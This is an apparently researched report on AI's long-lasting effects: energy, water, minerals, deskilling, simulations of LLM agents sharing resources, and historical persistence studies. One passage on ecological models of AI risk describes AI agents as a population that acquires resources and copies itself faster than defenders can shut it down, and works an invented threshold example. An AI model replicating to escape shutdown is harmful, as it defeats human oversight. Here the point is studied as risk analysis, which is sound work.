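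The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, estimates data centres' electricity use from server shipments. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, it estimates that the world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025, a little over 1.5% of all electricity. That was 17% more than in 2024, while electricity use by AI-focused data centres rose by 50%. The agency expects the total to reach about 950 TWh in 2030.

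These totals include electricity used for email, films and bank records. *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026) projects that AI-focused centres will triple their electricity use by 2030, while conventional centres will increase theirs by about 40%. Those growth rates fit the 2025 and 2030 totals only if AI-focused centres used about 170 TWh in 2025, a third of that year's total.

The research group Epoch AI instead starts from chip sales, multiplying the number of each type sold by its maximum rated power, then by 2.5 to allow for cooling, networking and other equipment. By this method, all the AI chips sold as of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts (GW), close to the peak demand of New York State. At full power for a year, they would use 263 TWh. Some gap between this and 170 TWh is to be expected, because chips seldom run at full power and many were sold late in the year. But the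 multiplier of 2.5 comes from a single server design, so an error in it would shift the whole estimate.

Measurements of AI systems in use become outdated quickly. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) reports 93 large "AI factories" with a projected capacity of around 50 GW, though some may never open.

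Data centres use roughly 4.5% of electricity in the United States, according to *US data centers' electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says* (Marshall, 2026). *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, 2026) forecasts that this share will reach 11.8% by 2030, with a range of 9.5% to 15.3%, which is wide for a forecast only four years ahead.

To estimate emissions, analysts multiply electricity use by the carbon released per unit of power, which depends heavily on the local mix of power stations. The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025) gives the IEA's figure of 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year for all data centres, about 0.4% of the global total of 41.6 billion tonnes. The IEA now expects about 350 million tonnes in 2035. *The Environmental Impact of AI Servers and Sustainable Solutions*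 (2026) estimates that AI servers in the United States alone will emit 24 to 44 million tonnes a year by 2030.

Company reports are harder to interpret. Schön and colleagues note that Google's emissions were 51% higher in 2024 than in 2019, but that figure covers everything the company does.

### Water

A data centre *withdraws* water when it takes it from a river, an aquifer or the mains, and *consumes* the part it doesn't return locally, most of which evaporates. Pérez-Ortiz puts the consumption of a very large site at about 19 million litres a day. Google's data centre in Council Bluffs, Iowa, consumed about 4.9 billion litres of drinking water in 2024, or about 13 million litres a day.

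Meters at data centres miss most of the water the centres consume, because the power stations that supply them also evaporate water. The 2024 edition of the Berkeley report estimated that US data centres consumed 66 billion litres on site in 2023 and another 800 billion litres through the electricity they bought. Including power stations therefore affects the total far more than the accuracy of the meters does. *The Environmental Impact of AI Servers and Sustainable Solutions* projects that US AI servers will consume 200 to 300 billion gallons a year, or roughly 760 to 1,140 billion litres. It describes this as cooling water, but a figure that large makes sense only if it includes the water used by power stations.

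National totals of water use are also a poor measure of harm, because a litre matters more in a desert than beside a large river. Pérez-Ortiz cites an analysis of 14,000 data centre assets which found that one in four may face greater water scarcity by 2050.

### Minerals, chip-making and discarded hardware

An ordinary server weighs about 15.8 kg. Schön and colleagues report that this includes about 12.3 kg of iron and related metals, 1.4 kg of aluminium, 1 kg of copper, 60 g of tin and 1.2 g of gold. Manufacturers don't publish the same details for AI servers, which probably contain more copper, aluminium and rare earths.

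The amount of a material in a server is a poor guide to the damage done by producing it. Servers contain very little tin, but tin mining has harmed coral reefs and reduced biodiversity in the Indonesian province of Bangka Belitung. Refining aluminium ore leaves about 1.35 tonnes of caustic "red mud" for each tonne of alumina, and this waste needs long-term storage. Nobody has worked out how much of either problem AI accounts for.

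Making chips adds to AI's environmental footprint. Google's study of its own AI chips, which Schön and colleagues describe, found that making and transporting each chip released between 208 and 585 kg of carbon dioxide equivalent. The study left out water and chemical waste. Estimates of water withdrawals by all the world's chip factories range from under 200 billion litres a year, scaled up from one Taiwanese manufacturer, to 450 billion, scaled up from factories in the European Union. One likely reason for the gap is that Taiwan recycles more of its water.

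The best-known figure for discarded hardware is a projection from *E-waste challenges of generative artificial intelligence* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). The paper modelled server purchases and replacement, and projected 1.2 to 5 million tonnes of waste between 2020 and 2030. The world threw away about 62 million tonnes of electronics in 2022 alone. The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Sustainability risks and allocative harms* warns that lead, mercury and cadmium from such waste get into soil and water.

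### The rebound effect

All of these are direct effects, which come from building and running the machines. Indirect effects come from what people do with AI or because of it. One is the *rebound effect*, in which efficiency makes something cheaper and the extra consumption that follows offsets part or all of the saving.

Suppose a law firm has AI summarise 1,000 documents a day at 10 watt-hours each, using 10 kilowatt-hours (kWh) in total. A new model halves both the energy and the price per document. With the same workload, the firm would use 5 kWh. If it summarises 1,600 documents because of the lower price, it uses 8 kWh, and the rebound cancels 60% of the saving. If it summarises 2,500, it uses 12.5 kWh, which is more than before. Economists call this last case the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who described it for coal in 1865.

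The dividing line depends on how strongly people respond to price. If halving the price multiplies use by 2^ε, where ε is the price elasticity of demand, then energy use changes by a factor of

½ × 2^ε = 2^(ε−1)

Energy use rises whenever ε is greater than 1. In the law firm's last case it is about 1.3.

Demand for AI appears to be growing faster than its energy efficiency. The IEA reports that energy use per task has fallen at least tenfold a year, yet AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025. If the mix of tasks had stayed the same, people would have had to run 15 times as many to use that much electricity. The number of users at major providers only tripled, and part of the growth came from heavier work, since making a video or running an AI agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query.

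This doesn't measure the rebound, because many people would have taken up AI even at the old price, and some came for abilities that older models lacked. Still, efficiency gains are unlikely to reduce total use soon. Sevilla finds in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it, so customers are ready to use any capacity that efficiency gains free up.

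Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford (2025), in *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects*, argue that technical efficiency alone can't guarantee less environmental harm, but they don't estimate the size of the rebound. The IEA has since modelled one part of it, and finds that if AI speeds up economic growth, world energy demand in 2035 could be 1 to 4% higher than otherwise, or roughly 6 to 25 exajoules (EJ) at today's level of demand. It also estimates that well-documented uses of AI could save over 13 EJ by then, if companies overcome the barriers to adopting them. These ranges overlap, so it is uncertain whether AI would raise or lower energy demand overall.

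### Three case studies and some measured savings

Schön and colleagues illustrate indirect effects with cases from farming, oil and waste sorting. Each case rests on two of their six interviews, which lasted 30 to 60 minutes. They say these cases can't establish how common any of the effects are.

AI's role in opening new oil sites still deserves attention, because even a small effect on oil use would be large compared with AI's direct footprint. Burning a barrel of oil releases about 0.43 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so data centres' 180 million tonnes a year equal the emissions from about 420 million barrels, or about four days of world consumption. If AI led people to burn just over 1% more oil, it would add as much carbon dioxide as all the world's data centres do. Nobody has measured whether AI has increased oil use, and doing so would require estimating how much oil companies would have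 found and sold without it.

Some small-scale savings are supported by better evidence than the harms in these cases. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports a test in which an AI system ran the cooling equipment at two real sites. The AI system used about 9% less energy than the existing controls at one site and 13% less at the other. This was a direct comparison, but two buildings can't represent all buildings.

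Google and American Airlines tested whether AI could help pilots avoid contrails, the heat-trapping streaks of ice cloud that form behind aircraft. Google's *How AI is helping airlines mitigate the climate impact of contrails* (2023) reports 70 test flights on which pilots used AI predictions to choose their altitude. Satellite images showed 54% less contrail than on flights without the predictions, but the test flights burned 2% more fuel. A contrail lasts for hours, while some of the carbon dioxide from the extra fuel stays in the air for centuries. A flight that used the predictions could therefore cause less warming on the day but slightly more in 2300 than a flight that didn't.

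### Skills, delegation and suppliers

The clearest evidence of lost skill comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one potentially precancerous growth in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones. The study wasn't randomised, so differences between patients or a heavier workload could explain part of the fall. It also didn't test whether the doctors' skill would have recovered if the centres had withdrawn the AI.

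A randomised experiment avoids the first problem. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library, half of them with an AI assistant. On a test afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%. Those who had asked the assistant for explanations did better than those who had let it write the code. The experiment measured skill that people failed to gain during a short exercise, which may differ from skill that experts lose over years. Failure to gain skill could be more serious for a society, because experts must first learn their skills as beginners.

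Good measurements of how many decisions people delegate are scarcer. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Economic Index* reported that people handed over a whole task, with little further discussion, in 39% of sampled conversations with its AI system, up from 27% about eight months earlier. An AI system classified the conversations, and the sample covers only one company's users. A request for a finished birthday poem counts as much as a question about which patients to treat first, so the figure is better evidence of how often people delegate than of how much power they hand over.

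Reliance on a few suppliers is easier to measure. Epoch AI estimates from sales data that Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI computing power, and that Google and Amazon design much of the rest. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Ownership and use are less concentrated than chip design. Epoch AI finds that the leading AI laboratories don't use most of the world's AI computing power, although OpenAI and Anthropic have been increasing their share.

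A supplier's market share doesn't show how hard it would be for its customers to leave. A hospital might be able to switch to a different AI model within a week and still depend on the same chip designer. Records of how well hospitals, banks and councils cope during AI outages would be more informative.

### How long each effect would last

If people stopped using AI, some of these effects would end the same day and others would never end. The duration can vary widely even within one category, such as water use. Shiklomanov (1993), in *World Fresh Water Resources*, estimated that river water is replaced every 16 days on average, while groundwater takes about 1,400 years. A data centre that draws on a river therefore has little effect on it a season after closing, but one that empties a deep, slowly refilling aquifer could cause a shortage that lasts for centuries.

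Carbon dioxide has no single lifetime, because the ocean and land absorb it at several different speeds. Joos, Roth and colleagues (2013), in *Carbon dioxide and climate impulse response functions*, ran a range of climate and carbon-cycle models and fitted a curve to the average result. The share of a pulse of carbon dioxide still in the air after *t* years is roughly

0.217 + 0.224e^(−t/394) + 0.282e^(−t/36.5) + 0.276e^(−t/4.3)

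More than a quarter of the gas disappears within a couple of decades, but the first term does not shrink on this timescale. About 41% of the gas remains after 100 years, 32% after 300 and nearly a quarter after 1,000.

Nobody has measured how long lost skills stay lost, but the length of a career allows a rough estimate. If people qualify at 25 and retire at 65, a profession that stopped training people in a skill would still have some members who could teach it for about 40 years. During that time, a few years of retraining might be enough to restore the skill. After that, people would have to relearn it from records, and rebuilding a full profession could take another generation.

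| Effect | Present size | If AI use stopped | Basis for the lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity use | About 170 TWh a year at AI-focused data centres | Ends at once | By definition |
| Water taken from rivers | No reliable global total; 4.9 billion litres a year from all sources at one large site | Weeks | Shiklomanov's average for rivers |
| Water taken from deep aquifers | No reliable global total | Up to centuries or longer | Shiklomanov's average for groundwater |
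| Carbon dioxide | 180 million tonnes a year from all data centres | 32% remains after 300 years | Joos and colleagues |
| Toxic metals in discarded hardware | 1.2 to 5 million tonnes of hardware, 2020 to 2030 | No natural end, though burial or clean-up can contain them | Lead, mercury and cadmium are elements and don't break down |
| Extinct species | No count of extinctions due to AI | Permanent | By definition |
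| Lost skills | Detection rate down from 28.4% to 22.4% in one study | Perhaps a generation | Length of a working life; not measured |
| Reliance on one chip designer | Over 60% of AI computing power | Ends at once, along with any service that can't run without AI | By definition |

The table shows only how long effects persist. To find AI's counterfactual effect, an analyst would also have to work out whether the aquifer would have run dry or the species would have died out without AI.

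An analyst comparing effects after 300 years has to multiply the current size of each by the share that remains. Suppose one effect measures 100 units today and fades by 1% a year, while another measures 10 units and fades by 0.1%. After three centuries, 5 units of the first remain and 7.4 of the second. The second becomes larger than the first after about 256 years. Electricity use, which gets the most attention today, would fall to zero long before then.

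An effect can last for centuries and still be small. If data centres released 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year for 30 years and then closed, about 1.7 billion tonnes would still be in the air three centuries later. That is about 4% of what the world now emits in a single year, and it would add only slightly to warming.

A short-lived effect can matter long after it ends if it causes a permanent one. A data centre might take water from a spring during one dry summer, and the spring might recover by the following year. But if the only population of a freshwater snail lived there and died out that summer, the species would still be extinct in 2326, and totals of AI's water use would not show the loss.

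## Experiments and simulations with AI societies

Field measurements cover only the few years in which people have used AI widely, but researchers can simulate many seasons or generations quickly and change one rule at a time. Most of these simulations use *agents* built on large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. Each agent receives a written description of its situation and replies with a decision, such as how many fish to catch.

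### Sharing a lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced the GovSim test. In its fishing version, five agents share a lake that can hold 100 tonnes of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, see what everyone took, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the limit, but if fewer than 5 tonnes remain, the fish never recover. The agents can take 10 tonnes each indefinitely, because the 50 tonnes they leave grow back to 100. If each takes 11, the lake is empty in the fourth month.

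Two other versions replaced the fish with pasture and clean river water. GPT-4o, the best of the 15 models, sustained the resource for the full 12 months in eight of 15 runs. Most models never did. Agents that couldn't talk overused the resource by 22%, and adding a greedy newcomer cut GPT-4o's successes from eight to five. Telling agents how much the group could take before stocks fell added about four months to the average survival time. This reminder was meant to make them consider what would happen if everybody acted the same way, but it also meant they didn't have to calculate the limit themselves.

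In Borah's *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), four agents share a similar pool for 12 rounds, and one of them may have extra power. A boss chooses after seeing what the others took. A king also chooses last, but can take everything that remains. In the harshest version, the king tells the others how large the pool is and can lie about it. The table shows the share of runs that lasted all 12 rounds, with five runs per cell.

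| Model | Equals | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-4o succeeded every time among equals in Borah's game but only about half the time in GovSim, so the rules must account for much of the difference. The scoring is one likely reason. In Borah's game, an agent that takes $3 more gains one point but loses three-quarters of a point from its share of what remains, whereas agents in GovSim earn nothing from fish left in the lake until someone catches them.

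Better reasoning didn't reliably prevent collapse. In a separate test, o4-mini spotted every false announcement by a king, yet its groups collapsed in every run where the king could lie. One agent with unlimited access can empty the pool even if the others behave carefully.

Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, let five AI agents that shared a lake write laws as short computer programs, vote on them and live under them. The laws appeared to help only when there were enough fish for everyone. With plenty of fish, the share of runs in which no agent starved rose from 52.5% without laws to 75% with them, although this difference wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. When the lake could no longer feed all five agents, the share was 0% without laws and 2.5% with them.

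Giving groups savings at the start raised the share that succeeded from 2.5% to 27.5%, and so did letting the agents reason at greater length. Ten of the eleven groups that succeeded with savings kept all their members, whereas all eleven that succeeded with longer reasoning survived by expelling someone. Agents often drafted expulsion laws and then voted them down, but their votes depended heavily on how the law was presented. In a controlled replay, one such law passed 8% of the time when the preview named the agent it would expel and 55% of the time when the expulsion would come later. These votes are therefore weak evidence of any settled disposition in the models.

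In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) looked for the point at which AI agents fail to conserve a shared resource. Four agents drew on an energy reserve and couldn't communicate. Their combined need stayed at 11 kilowatt-hours a round while the researchers varied how fast the reserve refilled. Agents from all three model families kept the reserve healthy as long as its maximum refill rate at least matched their need. When need exceeded that rate by 20%, the agents drained the reserve almost completely within 24 rounds in 29 of 30 runs. They could have avoided this by cutting flexible use, since a plan calculated under the same rules kept the reserve going. Greater reasoning effort helped Gemini considerably, but not GPT or Grok.

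### How a small excess empties a fishery

The energy reserve refills fastest when it is half full, and a simple model of a fishery works the same way. Few fish produce few young, while a crowded lake has little room for more. Suppose an invented lake holds up to 100 tonnes, and a stock of *S* tonnes changes each year to

S + 0.4S(1 − S/100) − H

where *H* is the yearly catch. Regrowth peaks at 10 tonnes a year, when the lake holds 50 tonnes. The lake starts full.

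| Yearly catch | Stock after 24 years | What happens eventually |
|---|---|---|
| 9.5 tonnes | 63 tonnes | Settles at about 61 tonnes |
| 10.1 tonnes | 57 tonnes | Runs out after nearly 150 years |
| 10.5 tonnes | 52 tonnes | Runs out in year 61 |

No catch above 10 tonnes can last. But at 10.1 tonnes, regrowth almost replaces the catch when the lake is about half full, so the stock stays near that level for decades before declining at an increasing rate. A 24-round experiment would end with more than half the fish still in the lake, and an observer could easily mistake the fishery for a sustainable one. Short simulations are therefore good at revealing large excesses but often miss small ones that take a century to do their damage.

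The collapse also depends on the fishing rule. If people caught 20% of the fish stock each year instead of a fixed tonnage, the stock would settle at 50 tonnes. Raising the share to 21% would lower that to 47.5 tonnes, with no collapse. A simulation that leaves out such a rule could greatly exaggerate the risk of collapse.

### Norms across generations of agents

Other experiments replace some of the agents after each generation. In Vallinder and Hughes's *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), agents could give something up to help others and earn a reputation for doing so. The more successful half of each generation survived, and new agents wrote their strategies after receiving the survivors' advice. Over ten generations, cooperation rose among agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell among those running on GPT-4o.

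Such changes need not come from success or failure in the game, since newcomers might rewrite strategies in a consistent direction whatever the survivors had earned. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) included a control for this. Twenty agents did arithmetic for 25 rounds, and each agent that went bankrupt was replaced by one with an altered copy of a successful agent's instructions. Accuracy rose from 37% to 94% when the market fined mistakes, but fell from 37% to 10% when it charged for the length of answers. In the control, which removed agents at random, accuracy rose from 38% to 67%. That rise wasn't statistically significant, but it suggests that about half the improvement in the market that fined mistakes might have happened without selection.

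The fall to 10% is relevant to Landry and Ellen's argument that selection could spread harmful traits among machines without any machine intending it. The agents didn't know the payment rule and received no feedback. The market didn't reward mistakes, but instructions that produced short answers also produced wrong ones. The experiment shows that selection can spread harmful traits this way when researchers supply the copying, variation and bankruptcies, but it doesn't show how often those conditions will occur outside the laboratory.

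Group size can greatly affect how well AI agents cooperate. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated 512 users who tended to copy the AI set-ups of users earning more than they did. After 2,000 generations, groups of four sharing a resource scored 91% on a scale from the worst possible outcome to the best. Groups of 64 scored 15% because selfish set-ups had taken over. Cooperators are more likely to be grouped together and prosper when groups are small.

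A norm may last through such an experiment only because the software preserves it. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), agents vote on a norm and the program announces it again in later rounds, so no agent has to remember or teach it. Experimenters also usually tell the agents what they stand to gain, as *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) points out, so the games show that LLMs can sustain norms but not what LLMs would treat as important without a score.

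### When people and AI learn from each other

AI could also narrow the range of opinion among people. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which an AI system learns its users' opinions and repeats them back. The users take this as independent confirmation and become more confident in those opinions, and the system then learns from them again.

In their mathematical model, *n* people try to estimate a number. Each makes noisy measurements and also consults the AI, which combines everyone's estimates. Let *a* be the weight the AI gives each person's estimate and *b* the weight each person gives the AI's, where 1 means as much as their own. The group settles on a false answer if

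n × a × b > 1

In a group of 100 people with both weights at 0.09, the product of the group size and the two weights is 0.81, and the group finds the truth. If both weights rise to 0.11, the product is 1.21, and the group becomes certain of something false even though accurate evidence keeps arriving. This is another tipping point, but larger groups aren't necessarily more likely to cross it, because people may give each voice less weight as the group grows. The model also leaves out fact-checking.

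The simulation replaced numbers with opinions on four topics taken from a Reddit debating forum. One hundred simulated people repeatedly consulted an adviser that could see all their views. Opinions clustered near one extreme on every topic. But the same small model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played both the people and the adviser, so the agreement may partly reflect that model's biases. Qiu and colleagues want future simulations to include new evidence that could change people's minds.

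Their data on real use are less clear. They analysed a year of chatbot conversations from about 167,000 users and measured the variety of concepts related to morality, politics or religion. Variety fell over time among people using GPT-4 and rose among those using GPT-3.5-turbo. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at all three model updates they could study. When they followed the heaviest users individually, all six measures indicated a loss of variety after updates, but only two of these results were statistically significant.

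Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know why variety dropped at the updates. The data also record only what people typed, and someone who stops discussing religion with a chatbot may still hold the same beliefs. A year of mixed trends can't establish lock-in, but the results are a reason to run a randomised trial.

### Risk indicators from ecology

Ecologists have long used models to study when populations grow, settle or crash. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026), which the research organisation RAND posted in June, derives three indicators of AI risk from models of populations and ecosystems to illustrate a new approach to assessing risk. Such an indicator is useful only to the extent that the ecological model matches the AI systems it describes.

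*Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) models AI agents as a population that grows as its members acquire resources and shrinks as defences remove members. Growth depends on how capable each agent is if they work alone, but if they collaborate, there can be a critical population size above which gains exceed losses.

A population of AI agents can have a critical size, below which it shrinks and above which it grows, even if individual agents are no more capable in larger groups. As an invented example, suppose defenders shut down 5% of agents each week, and each agent's weekly chance of adding a copy is 0.1% multiplied by the number of agents. The critical size is then 50. On average, a group of 40 gains 1.6 agents a week and loses 2, while a group of 60 gains 3.6 and loses 3. To find the real threshold, *Ecology of AI Agents* proposes deploying larger populations gradually while testing how their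 abilities change with size.

In *Complex systems perspective in assessing risks in artificial intelligence*, Kondor, Hafez and colleagues (2024) want assessments to include people as well, and to model the feedback between technology, inequality and collective decisions. Such assessments would be closer to the pathways described earlier but harder to test, because a society can respond to a warning by changing its rules.

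### Getting closer to centuries

A simulated generation has no fixed length in real time. If the users in Willis and colleagues' simulation reconsidered their AI set-ups every week, 2,000 generations would take about 38 years, or 2,000 years if they did so once a year. Willis and colleagues claim only to show where the population tends to settle, not how long it would take to get there.

The simulated worlds are also much simpler than real ones. Rehm's has laws and Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' has a reserve that wears out, but the agents have no courts or neighbouring countries and cannot invent new technologies such as fish farming. Many of the 2026 studies used small, cheap models, so stronger ones might behave differently. A simulated collapse shows that a mechanism can work, and changing the rules shows what it is sensitive to, but neither gives a yearly hazard rate for a real fishery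 or parliament.

An experiment with people comes closer to measuring whether AI's influence persists. In *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) asked participants to collect points by moving through a network. The best strategy was to accept early losses, and only one person in 600 discovered it in the all-human groups. Fifteen other groups had three AI players in the first generation that had discovered the strategy through practice. Each later generation had eight new people, who each chose a player from the previous generation to learn from. Nine of the fifteen groups still used the AI's strategy in the fourth generation after the machines had gone.

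All fifteen groups had the strategy in the first of those four generations, so six lost it over three handovers. At a constant rate, that is a 16% chance of loss per handover. If each handover took 25 years, roughly a human generation, the strategy would have a 13% chance of lasting three centuries. This estimate is unreliable because the participants had no schools or textbooks, and the groups that lost the strategy early may have been the ones that never learned it well.

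A better design would combine this kind of experiment with a slowly regrowing resource. Researchers could randomly assign groups to have AI throughout, to lose it after a few generations, or never to have it. The groups could amend their rules, and would face worn-out equipment and unexpected inventions. Varying the number of rounds per generation would show whether norms fade as more rounds are played or as people are replaced.

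An experiment with 100 groups and 12 handovers would be large enough to distinguish a 1% chance of losing a norm at each handover from a 0.1% chance, since about 11 groups would lose the norm at the higher rate and about one at the lower. With eight people per generation, each version of the experiment would need 10,400 people, about nine times as many as Brinkmann and colleagues recruited. Researchers would still need records of real institutions to find out how many years pass between handovers.

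## Historical evidence on how long effects last

Historical records of farms, laws and states cover centuries, which is longer than experiments can run. Researchers usually look for a place where something changed long ago, find a similar place where it didn't, and compare the two today. The main difficulty is that the two places may have differed before the change.

### Roman farms under a French forest

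Farmers worked about 20 hectares of a limestone plateau in north-eastern France between about AD 50 and 250, then left. Forest grew back, and there is no sign of farming there since. Dupouey, Dambrine and colleagues mapped the remaining walls, tiles and pottery, then surveyed soil and plants on 43 plots, from old house sites to apparently undisturbed ground (*Irreversible Impact of Past Land Use on Forest Soils and Biodiversity*, 2002).

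Soil at the house sites still held four times as much available phosphorus as the undisturbed soil. Lesser periwinkle grew on every plot in the heavily used areas but on only 24% of the others. Lily of the valley grew on 18% of the plots in the heavily used areas and 81% of the others. The phosphorus probably came from manure and ash, and it has stayed because trees take it up and return it to the soil when their leaves fall. Many old-woodland plants spread slowly and compete badly on rich soil, so they have never come back.

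The heavily used ground had 29 species that grew nowhere else on the site, while the less disturbed ground had 15. Roman farming would therefore count as an improvement under a simple species count but as a loss under a measure of ecological integrity, because the old farmyards lack the forest's characteristic plants.

*Present forest biodiversity patterns in France related to former roman agriculture* confirms the pattern across a wider forested region on acid soils, and *Romans Shape Today's Vegetation and Soils* reports similar traces around Roman sheep pens in southern French grassland. These additional sites matter because a single site can be unrepresentative, and its farmers may have picked unusual ground to begin with. Together, the studies show that two centuries of farming can alter an ecosystem for well over a thousand years.

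### Forced labour in Peru

From 1573 to 1812, under a forced labour system called the *mita*, Spain's colonial government made more than 200 Indigenous communities in Peru and Bolivia send a seventh of their adult men to work in silver and mercury mines. Communities outside a fixed boundary were exempt. *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (Dell 2010) compares districts on either side of one stretch of that boundary. If everything else changes gradually across the boundary, a sudden jump in living standards there is probably due to the *mita*.

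The two sides of the *mita* boundary had similar elevations and similar shares of Indigenous households. They had also paid about the same taxes in 1572, when officials set rates by what each district could afford. By 2001, households on the *mita* side consumed about 25% less. Stunted growth among children was about 6 percentage points more common there, in a region where the average was 40%.

The stunting result is the stronger of the two because it draws on the heights of more than 100,000 schoolchildren. The consumption figure comes from fewer than 1,500 households and isn't statistically significant in the model that adjusts most flexibly for location.

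Dell also traced how the effect could have outlived the *mita* by almost 200 years. The colonial government kept large landowners out of *mita* districts because they would have competed for workers. Elsewhere, landowners had secure titles and enough political influence to get roads built. Their estates were broken up in the 1970s, but farmers still use the roads to reach markets. A single hazard rate describes this persistence poorly, because the effect passed from a labour law to land ownership and then to roads, and each lasted long enough to shape the next.

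### The plough and women's work

Beliefs can also persist. The economist Ester Boserup proposed in 1970 that ploughing, which takes more upper-body strength than hoeing and is harder to combine with childcare, pushed women out of the fields. The belief that women belong at home outlasted the farming that encouraged it.

Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn (2013), in *On the Origins of Gender Roles*, used records of 1,265 ethnic groups to test whether ancestral plough use is linked to women's participation in the labour force today. They matched the groups to a map of modern languages to estimate what share of each country's people had plough-using ancestors. Across 165 countries, a share of 100% rather than zero was associated with a participation rate about 12 percentage points lower in 2000, after adjusting for income, climate and several other factors. The average rate was 51%.

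The gap in women's employment is smaller within countries. Survey data showed almost no difference between districts of the same country, although plough ancestry was still associated with less equal attitudes. Census data on 4.5 million women in eight countries showed a gap of 4 points between ethnic groups living in the same district. Alesina and colleagues suggest that the survey result is weaker because they had to infer people's ancestry from where they live. National laws and other differences between countries may also account for part of the 12 points.

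Even the larger figure is small compared with recent change. Among American women aged 35 to 44, participation rose from 25% to 46% between 1950 and 1970. An influence that is still detectable after centuries can therefore have a smaller effect than twenty years of social change.

### Whether the statistics hold up

The economist Morgan Kelly argues that many findings of this kind look stronger than they are because neighbouring places resemble one another. Standard formulas treat each place as separate evidence, much like counting 100 reports of rain from one village as reports from 100 villages, and so make the results look too precise.

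*The Standard Errors of Persistence* (Conley and Kelly, 2024) shows that a historical variable can appear to predict a modern one when the two are unrelated, because nearby places tend to be similar. Conley and Kelly invented a "historical" and a "modern" variable for 250 imaginary towns. The two were unrelated, but nearby towns had similar values, so the 250 towns carried about as much information about an average as 12 independent ones would. Researchers usually call a result significant if its t-statistic, the estimate divided by its standard error, is above about 2. With unrelated variables, that should happen about 5% of the time, but here it happened 38% of the time.

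Kelly's *Understanding Persistence* found that adjusting for geographical trends typically cut effect sizes in 25 studies by more than half. Conley and Kelly later re-ran one leading calculation from each of 30 published persistence studies. Simple controls for location made 11 of the results statistically insignificant. Their full method also removes broad geographical patterns and divides the map into a few large clusters. Under that method, only two results were significant at the 5% level and two more at the 10% level.

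The plough result looks vulnerable because the original calculation did not correct for similarity between neighbouring countries. Its main estimate has a t-statistic of about 4.2, below the 4.4 required for true 5% significance with the imaginary towns, although the threshold would be different for real countries. Controlling for continent left the estimate almost unchanged, which is some reassurance, but neighbouring countries also resemble each other within a continent.

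There are good replies to Kelly's criticism. Conley and Kelly stress that a result that loses significance may still be real, because the data may be too weak to show whether it is. They also tested only one calculation per study, and many studies have other evidence. For example, Alesina and colleagues found less equal attitudes about gender among the children of immigrants from plough-using cultures than among other people who grew up in the same country. This makes national laws a less likely explanation, but the immigrants' home countries are still clustered geographically.

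Continent-wide patterns are less likely to distort Dell's comparison because it uses places close to one boundary, and the tax records from 1572 show no gap before the *mita* began. However, it treats each district as a separate cluster, and Conley and Kelly warn that many small clusters can give unreliable results. The French plots are also close together, and the researchers could measure the phosphorus that links the old farms to today's plants. The Roman finding is the most secure of the three, followed by Dell's and then the plough finding.

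### How the risk of ending changes with age

Persistence studies follow the effects of one event, while survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study death rates, follows a whole population and records how long each member lasts. *The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer and colleagues, 2023) applied survival analysis to 324 pre-modern states spanning five millennia, according to *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse, suggests analysis* (2023). A state's risk of ending rose steeply over its first two centuries and then levelled off. A few states lasted for millennia, but Chinese dynasties rarely lasted more than about 300 years.

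If the hazard rate were constant, a median lifetime of 200 years would mean a risk of about 0.35% a year. But if the rate changes with age, the annual risk differs between young and old states.

Suppose a state's yearly risk of ending rises steadily from 0.1% to 0.6% over its first 200 years and then stays there. These figures are invented, chosen so that about half of all states still last 200 years.

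| Question | Constant risk of 0.35% | Risk that rises with age |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a new state lasts 100 years | 70% | 80% |
| Chance that a new state lasts 300 years | 35% | 27% |
| Chance that a 200-year-old state lasts another 300 years | 35% | 17% |

An analyst who used the constant rate would underestimate a new state's chance of surviving its first century and greatly overestimate an old state's chance of surviving the next three centuries.

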